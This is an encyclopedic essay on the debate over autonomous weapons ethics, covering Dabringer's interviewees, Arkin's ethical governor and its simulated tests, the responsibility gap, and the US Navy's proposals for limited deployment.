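# Constraint and autonomy in military robot ethics: the factions and their aims

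## Who argues about armed robots, and what divides them

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, chiefly against incoming missiles and submarines. Since the mid-2000s a small community of roboticists, philosophers, military engineers and arms-control researchers has argued about whether robots should be allowed to do the same in more crowded places and against people, and within what limits. The argument took shape while the United States was rapidly buying unmanned aircraft. It had 167 in service in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010, according to Gerhard Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). A person still decided when the armed ones fired, so the dispute was largely about machines that did not exist yet.

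Writers on the subject classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. In 2010, for example, a Predator drone's crew could sit in Nevada, watch a target in Afghanistan by video and fire. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, as when one operator oversees a dozen armed robots and steps in only if something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the weapon's attacks. An old example is a naval mine that fires at passing submarines and ignores surface ships.

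These labels are hard to apply. Armin Krishnan, a political scientist who had just published *Killer Robots*, pointed out to Dabringer that an army can give each operator more and more machines and still report a human in the loop, even when the operator only supervises them. Krishnan also wondered how anyone would establish after an attack that a person had really been in the loop. Automatic modes can fail even in the narrow job of air defence. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode mistook a British Tornado and an American F-18 for enemy missiles and shot both down.

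Much of the quarrel concerns two rules of war. One, distinction, permits attacks only on combatants and military objects. The philosopher Peter Asaro gave an example from Afghanistan, where nearly every household kept a gun and a man who heard shooting in the street would naturally come out holding it. Even a sensor that detected every rifle would not show whether he was a combatant or a frightened civilian.

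Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, which might be the case for a strike on a barracks next to a full school. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued that there is no objective measure a computer could use to calculate this, and that the judgment depends on a commander's experience. He gave the example of a drone strike on a village that targeted an al-Qaeda leader and killed several children. Senior officers reportedly said they had known of the risk and thought the target worth it. DNA tests later showed that the man had not been there. Sharkey asked whether the commander would have reached the same judgment after just hearing that a party of American schoolchildren might be visiting. Humans made the decision in this example, and Sharkey conceded that they do the calculation badly too.

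### A small circle

The first meetings dealt with robot ethics broadly rather than mainly with weapons. In January 2004 the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto brought engineers and humanities scholars together in Sanremo for a symposium on "roboethics", a word Veruggio had coined for the occasion. The European Robotics Research Network then paid for a workshop in Genoa in early 2006, and more than fifty people contributed to the resulting "roadmap". Veruggio considered military robots one of the problems serious enough to need a separate investigation.

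The philosopher Andreas Matthias published a paper on responsibility for learning machines in 2004. Robert Sparrow's article "Killer Robots" followed in 2007, and Sharkey and Asaro had both published on armed robots by 2008. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote a report for the US Navy that same year. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was meanwhile designing his ethical governor, software that blocks a robot's lethal action unless encoded rules allow it. He published a book on the work in 2009. That spring, one issue of the magazine *IEEE Technology and Society* carried articles by Asaro, Sparrow and the Navy engineer John Canning.

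Dabringer interviewed most of these people at around the same time for a single book. The Austrian defence ministry published it through its Institute for Religion and Peace, and the army's press printed it. The book opens with an essay by Dabringer and Canning, followed by twelve interviews. The interviewees include the roboticists Bekey, Sharkey, Arkin and Veruggio (interviewed together with Operto), the philosophers Colin Allen, Sparrow, Asaro and John Sullins, the physicist and disarmament researcher Jürgen Altmann, the political scientists Krishnan and Peter W. Singer, and a developer, Roger Gay. Dabringer asked several of them what they thought of one another's proposals, so the book is unusually good evidence of who disagreed with whom. It is poorer evidence of what soldiers, or anyone in Russia or China, thought.

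Asaro remarked that the group working on the problem was still small and that most of its members seemed to be on the interview list. They knew each other well. Arkin had bet Sharkey a pint of beer that machines would be able to tell combatants from civilians in the field within twenty-five years, which Sharkey thought far too optimistic. Sparrow recalled how kind Arkin had been during a visit to Georgia Tech, but in the same answer called programming ethics into weapons "an obvious non-starter". Krishnan took extra care in describing Canning's views because Canning had not been entirely happy with how *Killer Robots* treated them.

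The military funded some of the work on robot ethics. Bekey had run a university laboratory partly on large Defense Department contracts in the 1990s. He grew uneasy about how armies were using robots and moved towards ethics, where the Office of Naval Research paid for the 2008 report. Allen said that both the US Navy and the US Army had funded work on ethical behaviour in robots. He granted that a cynic could see this as cover for more impersonal killing, but he thought a cynic would underrate the many officers with real moral worries. Among the critics, Altmann had support from the German Foundation for Peace Research for his study of armed unmanned vehicles, and Sharkey had held a British research-council fellowship for talking with the public about science.

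Researchers' opinions can't be reliably inferred from who funds them. Bekey took the Navy's money and remained troubled by military robots. Sparrow became interested in weapons after noticing, while writing about robot pets, how much of robotics the military paid for. Still, Asaro thought philosophers in this field had to ask themselves whether their work might help justify some terrible new weapon, and the funding arrangements made that a fair question.

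### What people mean by "autonomy"

Since Matthias's paper, writers throughout the literature have worried about a responsibility gap, an alleged situation in which no one can fairly answer for what an autonomous machine does. Sparrow, who did most to bring the idea into military ethics, argued that the gap would open only if a robot some day had so much independence that people felt obliged to say the robot itself chose to kill. In his view, a crew that flies a drone by remote control does the killing and answers for it. A machine that merely reacts to its surroundings, however sophisticated its computer, resembles a landmine, and responsibility lies with the people who designed it, ordered its use or put it there.

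Sparrow compared that case to a child soldier's. A child in battle acts, but nobody can hold the child fully to account, and it may be unfair to blame an officer who was ordered to send the child in. No one would then be responsible for some deaths, which Sparrow thought unacceptable in war. He acknowledged that no robot in 2010 came close to this condition, so people who cite the responsibility gap as an objection to existing weapons are claiming more than he did.

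Noorman and Johnson (2014) argued in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* that autonomy, the central concept in the debate, is a metaphor when applied to robots. The term comes from talk about people, who make choices and answer for them. Writers who apply it to machines tend to treat it as a black box, debating what follows from a robot's autonomy without looking at what its builders have built. The questions about responsibility change once someone examines how the robot works.

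The interviews of 2010 support their view that the meanings diverge widely. Bekey, an engineer, defined a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts, and he counted even a yes-or-no decision as thinking. By that standard a Predator was a robot when it took off, navigated and landed, but not when it fired. Pentagon planners used "autonomy" in a similarly modest sense. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the department on technology, defined it as a capability that lets some action of a system be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, call one such conception high-end automation. For Sparrow, by contrast, a fully autonomous being was the origin of its own actions. An officer who asks for more autonomy and a philosopher who dreads it may therefore have quite different machines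 in mind. Veruggio had noticed the same problem and proposed, perhaps only half in earnest, marking such words with a star when they describe robots, so that a robot's intelligence would be written as intelligence*.

Suppose a sentry gun on a border shoots a farmer. If "autonomous" means that the gun made a free choice, investigators have nobody to question. If it means high-end automation, they can question the engineers who set the programmed boundaries, the testers, the officials who passed the gun in its legal weapons review (a state's check, before adopting a weapon, that it can be used lawfully), and the commander who posted it where farmers walk. The argument is less convincing for machines that learn, the kind Matthias had written about. Veruggio warned that these may behave in ways their designers cannot predict.

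A list of names does not settle who will be held responsible, either. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2014), Noorman treated that as the outcome of continuing negotiation among the people involved over what the technology should do and what responsibility should mean. Johnson was more confident that existing liability law, insurance and public criticism will make humans take responsibility for their robots, according to the summary in Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*. That may hold for an insured civilian product, but in an army the parties to the negotiation are very unequal. Sparrow expected militaries to hold whoever ordered the weapon's use responsible. He supported this as better than holding nobody responsible, but doubted that it was fair to officers who could not have foreseen what the machine did. Krishnan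 would divide legal responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer, but thought moral responsibility was a harder problem, since soldiers may stop feeling guilty about deaths that a device has caused.

### Two questions instead of one line

Sullins (2013), in *An ethical analysis of the case for robotic weapons arms control*, divided the debate into two sides. Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow were strong critics who held that remote-controlled and semi-autonomous weapons have several moral failings, and that states must severely limit their use or perhaps give them up. Arkin and others thought such weapons could, at least in some cases, make the conduct of war somewhat more just. This grouping is a sound guide to who was arguing with whom, but the critics did not agree on whether to severely limit the weapons or give them up. Sparrow told Dabringer that using a remotely flown Predator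 would often be a moral duty if the alternative was to endanger a pilot for the same result. Later, in *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argued that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings was stronger than critics had usually allowed, though he still objected to it.

Commentators still divide the field into two extremes, though not always the same two. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) complains that the debate is pulled between fears of super-intelligent machines turning on their makers and a technocratic faith that faster processing and better data can solve war. Few of the people Dabringer interviewed would recognise themselves in either description. The critics of 2010 objected mainly that computers were not intelligent enough to be trusted with weapons.

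Participants differ in how much autonomy they accept and what they want it for. Three positions recur on how much to accept. The constraint position is that states may deploy armed robots if limits on targets, settings or behaviour are built in or imposed. The autonomy position is that machines should decide more, whether for military advantage, better conduct in war or the progress of AI. The prohibition position is that states should ban weapons that select and attack people without human control. The table gives the views eight people held around 2010.

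| | Autonomy they accepted in an attack | What they were after |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin | Robots may select and attack people, within encoded rules | Fewer war crimes and civilian deaths than human soldiers cause |
| Canning | Robots may attack weapons and vehicles; a person decides about attacks on people | Weapons that pass legal review, and disarming enemies instead of killing them |
| Allen | Took growing autonomy as a fact | Machines able to take the harm they do into account |
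| Krishnan | Defensive roles, away from civilians | Slower spread of the weapons, and limits that inspectors can check |
| Sparrow | Remote control; autonomy at most in narrow roles, such as firing back at enemy guns | Sparing soldiers without making wars easier to start |
| Sharkey | None in choosing whom to kill | Protecting civilians |
| Asaro | None in the use of lethal force | Better human decisions and clear responsibility |
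| Altmann | None; a person makes every decision to fire | Preventing an arms race and accidental war |

Arkin's position is the clearest reason for keeping the columns apart, because it has no stable place on a single scale from cautious to bold. He would let a robot choose and kill a human being, which Canning, who worked for the Navy, would not. He would also put stricter constraints on that robot than any soldier has. Arkin and Sharkey both aim to protect civilians, and Sharkey said that the same survey of American troops' ethics in Iraq had shocked them both, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Arkin wanted a machine without anger or the wish for revenge. Sharkey replied that it would have no compassion either, and wanted the money spent on training soldiers and holding them to account.

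People can also want the same machine for unrelated reasons. In 2010 the US Air Force's chief scientist called for far greater use of autonomous systems to gain capability, save manpower and cut costs. An engineer working on robot ethics and a budget officer could both support such a programme. This bothered Sharkey about Arkin's research, because the promise of a future ethical robot might quiet opposition to ordinary armed robots now. Asaro rather liked Arkin's governor but suggested a different use for it. He would put it on a weapon that a person controls, where it would warn the operator, who would have to override it to fire.

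Altmann and Asaro were on the same side and had just helped found the same committee for robot arms control, but they differed on what would change their minds. Altmann's case against autonomous attack relied on the weakness of AI, which he expected to stay below human judgment until some time between 2020 and 2030. He allowed that if robots ever did consistently better than people, one could argue that the laws of war would require armies to use them, although machines that capable might need to be banned on other grounds. Asaro said that even if a machine could tell soldiers from civilians as well as a human or better, that would not be a good argument for letting it kill. Recognising an enemy soldier does not settle whether killing him is necessary, and he may threaten only the robot.

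## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin backed his position with a design and a working prototype, which gave his critics a specific system to argue about rather than future robots in general. He claimed that in some kinds of battle, a robot under strict rules would one day break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die. In *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility*, Arkin (2011) granted that such machines could never be perfectly ethical, but held that they only had to do better than the people they replaced.

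He had several reasons for thinking they could. A soldier who can't tell whether the man in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, since the army would lose only a machine if it were destroyed. It feels neither fear nor anger, and in time it might carry better sensors than human eyes and combine reports from more sources before it fires. In a paper for UNODA (2017), the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin added that a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and that its presence might restrain them. He also cited the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He believed this happened partly because people under stress fit new information to what they already expect, and that engineers could build robots without this habit.

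Arkin relied on a US Army mental-health survey from the Iraq war, which had also shocked Sharkey, for evidence about soldiers. Seventeen per cent of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Just under a tenth said that their unit changed its rules of engagement, the orders about when it may fire, to get a mission done. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

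These are opinions and admissions rather than a count of unlawful attacks, so they show room for improvement but not how much. They also fit Arkin's proposal poorly, because the troops whose attitudes alarmed him were fighting a counterinsurgency in Iraq, the kind of war he would have kept his robots out of. He told Dabringer that he proposed the robots only for future, openly declared wars, in tasks such as countering snipers or clearing buildings. He did not want them used in places with many civilians, which ruled out much counterinsurgency.

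Arkin also believed that autonomous weapons were coming whatever he did. An enemy can jam a radio link, leaving a remotely operated robot useless unless it can carry on alone. Combat was also becoming too fast for people to make considered decisions under fire. He expected humans to stay in the loop only at a high level, giving orders such as to take a building with whatever force was necessary. He told Ubois in an interview for the Bassetti Foundation that he felt responsible for steering the technology because he was helping to create it. He could imagine a treaty against autonomous weapons, like the bans on blinding lasers and dumdum bullets, and did not oppose one. But he did not expect a ban soon and would not wait for one before acting. He later supported a moratorium.

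The case for the governor depends on Arkin's forecast that armies will field autonomous weapons anyway. If he is right, a robot with a governor replaces one without, and even a flawed governor is a gain. If a ban could still work, armies may field governed robots where they would otherwise have fielded none, and research that makes the weapon look respectable could do harm. The forecast is about politics, and Arkin's own examples of banned weapons show that states sometimes hold back. Armies that want autonomous weapons for their speed also may not want a component designed to stop those weapons from firing.

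### From "may not fire" to "must fire"

Arkin set out the design in 2007, in a 117-page technical report called *Governing Lethal Behavior*. The security writer Bruce Schneier found the report fascinating. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), he quoted its conclusion, where Arkin described these first steps as very preliminary and open to major revision. Arkin borrowed the word "governor" from James Watt, whose device kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's next action and the hardware that carries it out, and gives every proposed attack a second check.

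Arkin told Ubois that his design starts by forbidding an armed robot to use its weapon on its own under any circumstances. He then listed the conditions under which the laws of war forbid an attack and encoded each as a prohibition. After that, he looked for a few situations in which the robot would fire, each simple enough for existing technology to recognise. His first candidate was returning fire inside a marked zone, after an electronic check that the target was not a friend.

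For those situations he encoded obligations but not permissions. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy may also decide not to, but Arkin's robot has no such discretion. It attacks a lawful target only if a commander's rules of engagement require it to.

The governor keeps its rules in two stores. One holds the laws of war, which seldom change and can be altered only with special two-key authorisation. The other holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule has a type (prohibition or obligation), a source, a plain-language description, an on/off switch, and a logical formula. For example, the formula protecting cultural property applies the prohibition if the robot has properly identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

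Another part of the software produces such statements from the robot's sensors, maps and intelligence reports, and updates them every time the robot proposes an action. It also assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant, with a degree of certainty λ. Planners set a minimum certainty τ before the mission.

Arkin stated the general requirement in terms of sets: no action the robot takes may belong to the set of unethical lethal actions. His algorithm shows what this means in practice. Put together, its steps allow an attack only under this condition:

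$$\text{attack} \iff M \,\wedge\, (\lambda \geq \tau) \,\wedge\, (\forall c \in C_F : \neg c) \,\wedge\, (\exists c \in C_O : c) \,\wedge\, W$$

*M* stands for three conditions on the mission: commanders have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has assumed responsibility. The second term requires enough certainty about the target. *C<sub>F</sub>* is the set of active prohibitions, all of which must be false. *C<sub>O</sub>* is the set of active obligations, at least one of which must be true. *W* means that the software has found a weapon and a release position that break no prohibition and keep civilian harm within an accepted level. A single prohibition therefore blocks an attack no matter how many obligations require it. If the robot holds back because an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, it calls friendly forces to take him prisoner.

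For the last term, Arkin wanted a stricter rule than the usual doctrine of double effect, under which an attacker may foresee civilian deaths but may not intend them. He adopted the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of "double intention", which also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths and to accept some sacrifice in doing so.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, described a prototype of a further component, the responsibility advisor, which operates before a mission. The rules have ordinary-language descriptions attached partly for the advisor's use. Arkin told Dabringer that when an autonomous robot kills unlawfully, the fault always lies with a human, whether user, commander, politician, designer, manufacturer or scientist, and that he wanted the advisor to make it as clear as possible who that is. This only partly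 answers the worry about a responsibility gap, because the advisor can record a name but does not resolve Sparrow's doubt about blaming people for what they could not foresee.

People can also overrule the governor. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described a "don't shoot" button for stopping an attack, a two-person procedure for overriding the governor, and a notice to military lawyers. Ubois asked what would prevent a commander from turning the limits off. Arkin replied that a commander can also order human soldiers to commit crimes, and that with a robot there should be a clear line of responsibility back to whoever gave the instruction. The governor therefore does little to prevent deliberate crimes, but it provides evidence for a trial.

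### A convoy beside a hospital

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The drone flew along a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It could attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones" that the mission's planners had marked. The researchers set the drone's main software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

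In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the first kill zone. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. This triggered one of its prohibitions, so it blocked the attack and reported the reason.

The other test used more of the rule. The drone identified an enemy convoy in the second kill zone, with a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a taxi standing to the south. The simulation treated the identification as certain enough. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement included an obligation to attack enemy convoys. The governor still had to find an acceptable weapon and release position, using figures the researchers had made up.

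| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Distance at which civilians are in danger | Distance at which buildings are damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

A second table set the civilian harm the robot could accept for each level of military necessity, from one to five. The convoy rated a two, which allowed only low harm. The software took the most effective weapon, the bomb, and tried one release position after another. It rejected a position that would have damaged the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that, and any that would have damaged the apartment building, because too many civilians would have died. It eventually found a position that spared both buildings, and the governor allowed the attack although it might still kill the people in the taxi.

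The software moves to a less effective weapon only if it finds no acceptable position for a stronger one. It stopped once it found an acceptable place to drop the bomb, so it never compared the bomb's danger to the taxi with that of a missile, which endangered civilians within 20 feet instead of 2,000. The missile had only a one-in-five chance of destroying the convoy, but trying it would have risked no crew because the drone had none aboard, and under Walzer's principle attackers should make sacrifices for the sake of civilians. On that reading, the prototype fell short of the principle it was supposed to implement, although a programmer could fix this by changing the search order.

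The tests showed that software could apply a set of encoded rules to a described scene and block or redirect an attack, but not that the robot could produce the description. The researchers called accurate identification of targets, "despite the fog of war", a major assumption of the work, and Sharkey thought machines were incapable of it. The researchers had also yet to choose a method for weighing outside intelligence about a target. They did not put human pilots through the same scenes, so the tests could not show whether robots would behave better than people, which was Arkin's main claim. The convoy also stood next to an apartment building full of civilians, which was not the kind of place to which Arkin said he would confine his robots.

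### Bugs, and rules that need interpreting

Canning objected on practical grounds. In the essay he wrote with Dabringer, he pointed out that an industry exists to fix software after delivery. He argued that the chance of getting something as complex as an ethics module completely right the first time was near zero, even with extensive testing. Nobody could say how long it would take to remove all the errors, because nobody could know that none remained.

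Arkin's argument that the robot need only do better than soldiers answers a demand for perfection. The blanket refusal to fire also helps, since many errors would only keep the robot from firing. But if a map lacks a hospital, or the recognition software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the robot can kill the wrong people even when every later step works perfectly. Every robot with the same software also has the same fault, whereas a soldier's mistake is usually his own.

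The *Vincennes* shows how hard it can be to separate human error from machine error. Arkin attributed the disaster partly to psychology, but William Fleischman gave a different account in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*. The ship's computer system, he wrote, gave the climbing airliner a label that had belonged within the previous hour to a friendly fighter coming in to land, so the airliner seemed to be a descending warplane. None of the eighteen sailors and officers involved was willing to question the computer, and 290 people died. Fleischman, a computer scientist, considered reusing the label a mistake that undergraduates should have caught. A robot without the crew's expectations would still have received the wrong label.

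Asaro doubted that anyone could write the rules down properly. The laws of armed conflict, rules of engagement and just war theory mix laws, rules of thumb and principles, and people have to interpret them and weigh values against each other. He thought the governor treated all this as a black box to install in a robot. He asked whether a gun that will not fire at innocent people makes its owner more ethical, or just less likely to shoot them.

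Asaro's alternative was to design for a "moral user", a person who operates an armed robot remotely with equipment that helps them decide well. Researchers would first study what information people use when they make lethal decisions, what rules they follow, and what part emotion plays. They would then draw on experiments about moral intuition and how people estimate risk. Society would then have to decide which ethical standards it wanted to promote, and how far to enforce them on soldiers through technology. Asaro suspected that some of the results would be surprising. Arkin counted freedom from stress among a robot's advantages, but Asaro thought operators might need to feel some stress, and some sympathy for the people on the screen, in order to choose well.

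This was a research programme and, unlike Arkin's, had no prototype. It also keeps the weakness that Arkin wanted to remove, since a well-informed operator can still be vengeful. Asaro accepted that people are fallible and that, given enough time, a programmer could probably make a computer do better than a person in any well-defined case. But he expected real battles to keep producing cases that nobody had defined. He answered the argument that people are too slow by citing the "Star Wars" missile defence plan of the 1980s, whose supporters wanted a fully automatic response to nuclear attack. If the emergency is very unlikely and the system can fail in many ways, the automatic system may be a greater danger than the attack.

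Arkin chose war as his subject partly because he thought the rules were clear. He told Ubois that he had worked on a warfare robot rather than a babysitting one because the law states what is acceptable in war, and that the difficulty lies in understanding the situation. He was more cautious in his paper for UNODA, where he acknowledged that ethical codes are usually abstract, that their terms are open to interpretation, and that their rules often conflict.

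The prototype resolves conflicts by giving prohibitions priority. Proportionality is harder. Sharkey had argued that no objective measure of it exists, and the governor does not supply one. It looks up how much civilian harm is allowed in a table that somebody has filled in beforehand. The table in the tests was hypothetical, but at the highest level of necessity it allowed even high civilian harm. Somebody must decide which targets deserve that rating and what counts as "high". Asaro's problem of interpretation therefore remains, and it falls to people who have more time to think but cannot see the actual situation.

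### What a computer cannot decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), researchers at the technical university in Darmstadt, raised a more fundamental objection in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They described a situation in which one of two choices is clearly right and all the relevant information is available, yet no computer can always find the right choice.

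In their story, an engineer who may have reformed after a life of crime delivers software to control a railway switch. The software may contain an instruction that will one day send a train into a group of workers. A robot has the complete code and must decide whether to release the engineer. She should go free if the code is harmless and stay in custody if it is malicious.

The difficulty comes from the halting problem, which Alan Turing's work made famous. Suppose a program could always tell whether any other program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a second program that uses the first to examine its own code, then runs forever if the first predicts it will stop, and stops if the first predicts it will run forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

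Englert and colleagues argued that the robot's problem remains unsolvable even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly. For any program *B*, they described a quick program that takes an input of length *n*, runs the first *n* steps of *B* and then stops. If *B* has finished by then, the quick program runs one marked line before stopping. It therefore reaches that line on some input if and only if *B* eventually finishes. A robot that could always tell whether such a line will ever run could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In a military version, drones land on driverless vehicles, inspect their software for terrorist tampering and must use deadly force only if they find it.

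The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on Arkin's design. The robot in the story must judge any program anyone might write. The governor only compares a limited list of simple formulas with a limited list of statements, which a computer can always finish doing. Englert and colleagues said that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial, and they made no claim about whether a human guard would do better. Arkin claimed only that robots could do better than humans on the whole, and a theorem about the worst case does not contradict that.

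Englert and colleagues' result counts against anyone who promises a machine that will always act ethically. It also rules out a universal checker for weapons software, although engineers can still prove that a particular program meets its specification. Englert and colleagues recommended making such proofs compulsory, along with tamper-resistant records of what each machine does, but insisted that it would be best never to develop these weapons. They also worried that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse an atrocity as a mathematically unavoidable exception.

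### The charge of a smoke-screen

Some critics object to the governor's purpose. They see it as an ethical smoke-screen that makes weapons research look humane and a ban seem unnecessary. Sharkey made a mild form of this charge when he feared that a promised ethical robot would quiet opposition to ordinary armed ones. Fleischman was harsher, suggesting that the project might serve as "a salve to the consciences" of researchers who took public money for work they knew to be destructive.

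He reached this conclusion in two steps. First he argued that the goal was impossible, relying on a paper by Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who held that a formal system covering all of moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and fact. Combat changes too quickly for such a description. He then compared the governor to the Star Wars programme, from which the computer scientist David Parnas had publicly withdrawn, and said that scientists of good conscience should condemn Arkin's project too. Since he thought the goal was out of reach, he inferred that the money must be serving some other purpose.

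The first step is too strong. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also thought it might be possible to formalise important parts of ethical reasoning in a specific context, and Arkin was trying to do only that. He planned to begin with an extremely limited set of circumstances and add others only as the technology proved reliable. It is fair to ask whether a battlefield can ever be limited enough, but that is an engineering question, and an engineer can get the answer wrong without acting in bad faith.

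The known details of the funding do not suggest a propaganda effort. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project to the Army Research Office himself in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. He spent the first year on an opinion survey, the second on the design and the third on the prototype. He remembered the Army as hard to persuade, which it presumably would not have been if it had wanted moral cover. It was also unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon meant to use the system.

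Still, a project can provide cover without anyone intending it. Fleischman quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought that people who call a technology inevitable have given up their power to choose. This criticism applies to Arkin, whose justification depended on inevitability. Arkin was open about the case against him. In 2011 he wrote that roboticists should acknowledge their complicity in creating these weapons even if they took no military money. He also listed the main counterarguments, including that the weapons could make it easier to decide to go to war, that they could spread to other countries, and that the military might be reluctant to let a robot refuse an order. The last is especially awkward for him because the governor is meant to refuse to fire.

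### After the prototype

Much of the governor's later development was for uses other than weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that robots caring for children and the elderly would need moral limits too, and Arkin told the interviewer Weng that generality was the whole point of the architecture. His group then built a governor for people with early Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can strain their relationship, so a small humanoid robot intervenes when their behaviour towards each other goes outside acceptable bounds, following rules the researchers took from occupational-therapy manuals.

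Other groups worked on similar ideas, several of which Arkin reviewed for UNODA. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, researchers gave unmanned submarines constraints that catch violations before they happen, and tested whether the vehicles could complete a search without entering forbidden areas. A British group used formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, to establish that an unmanned civilian aircraft would choose the most ethical plan available, for example when fuel ran low. In Bristol, Vanderelst and Winfield added a layer to a robot's controller that predicts each action's results before the robot takes it. Their layer evaluates actions mainly by their consequences, whereas Arkin's governor starts from prohibitions. In 2017, Arkin thought the field was still at a very early stage and that use in battle was probably a decade or two away.

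He has since returned to weapons research with a different kind of project. In January 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Arkin, Wagner and two colleagues, working under a DARPA contract, proposed a score called an autonomous readiness level in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Two of the four worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

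The score has a number and sometimes a letter. Zero means that the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, and one means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mean that it improves on that minimum. The letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as "A" for reducing civilian harm under Walzer's principle. The researchers also want to consider problems that the original governor ignored, such as child soldiers, whom a soldier may lawfully shoot in self-defence but would prefer not to shoot.

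To score the weapon, the evaluators start with the claim that it acts ethically and break that claim into smaller ones until they reach claims they can check by observation. They rate the mission's difficulty and the weapon's capability in advance, then run the weapon through many simulated variations of the mission and rate what it does. Their example is the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, which Arkin's group first used about fifteen years earlier.

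The governor worked inside the robot at the moment of attack, whereas people judge a weapon's readiness level before they send it out, which makes the readiness level closer to a legal weapons review. It could be applied to a weapon with no governor. Simulated variations may expose failures that a couple of hand-built scenes would miss. Arkin and colleagues also plan to test how well the weapon senses its targets, which the early work took for granted. They had not finished the scheme when they described it, and they reported no scores for any weapon.

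## Two US Navy proposals for limited deployment

John Canning, a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, wanted armed robots to find and destroy weapons by themselves but leave every decision to attack people to a human. Under his rule, a machine could attack the "bow" or the "arrow", such as a tank, a rifle or a missile, but not the "archer". Arkin, by contrast, wanted a robot that could judge lawfully whether to kill a person. The Navy also paid for a 2008 report in which Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney tried to identify the hazards of armed robots before armies introduced them.

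### A meeting with the lawyers

Canning's rule began as an answer to a legal problem. On 23 September 2003, engineers at Dahlgren held a meeting about arming unmanned vehicles. Canning (2009) recalled in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that they wanted to know what it would take to build machines that decided for themselves when to fire. They invited lawyers from the Navy and the Secretary of Defense's office because they expected the law to be a major obstacle.

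Armed forces kept an operator in the loop to avoid killing someone by accident, so in practice each armed robot needed its own operator. In the 2006 presentation *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, Canning called this a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wanted to use robots in large numbers. People are usually the largest expense over a weapon's lifetime, so the military wanted one operator to run many machines.

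Any such machine would have to pass a legal weapons review. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review. According to Canning, the lawyers mainly ask three things:

1. Does the weapon cause needless suffering, or suffering out of proportion to the military advantage?
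2. Can its users control it well enough to direct it at lawful targets?
3. Does a treaty or an American law forbid it?

They answer for the weapon's intended use, since soldiers can misuse any lawful weapon.

The question about lawful targets was the difficult one for autonomous robots. Insurgents often dress like the civilians around them. Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, wrote that soldiers already struggled to tell the two apart and that it would be no easier for machines. Canning's conversations with the Navy's lawyers persuaded him that they were unlikely to approve a robot designed to attack people on its own and would require a human in the loop. They might let a robot designed to attack only weapons fire by itself.

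This is an engineer's account of what lawyers told him, and it describes a possibility rather than an approval. Because the review focuses on intended use, it gives the designer's stated purpose a lot of weight. Two robots that fire the same missile at the same doorway might fare differently in review because one was built to destroy rifles and the other to kill riflemen.

The laws of war do not generally distinguish between a weapon and the enemy soldier holding it. Canning quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that American forces could often target the gunman, the gun or both, and that "legally there's no difference". Canning knew his rule was stricter than the law, and he shortened the list of targets in the hope of overcoming legal and political objections to autonomous weapons.

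### Missiles, submarines and mines

Canning argued that the Navy and Army had been following his rule for decades without stating it. His 2006 presentation listed five weapons that could attack without a person approving each target.

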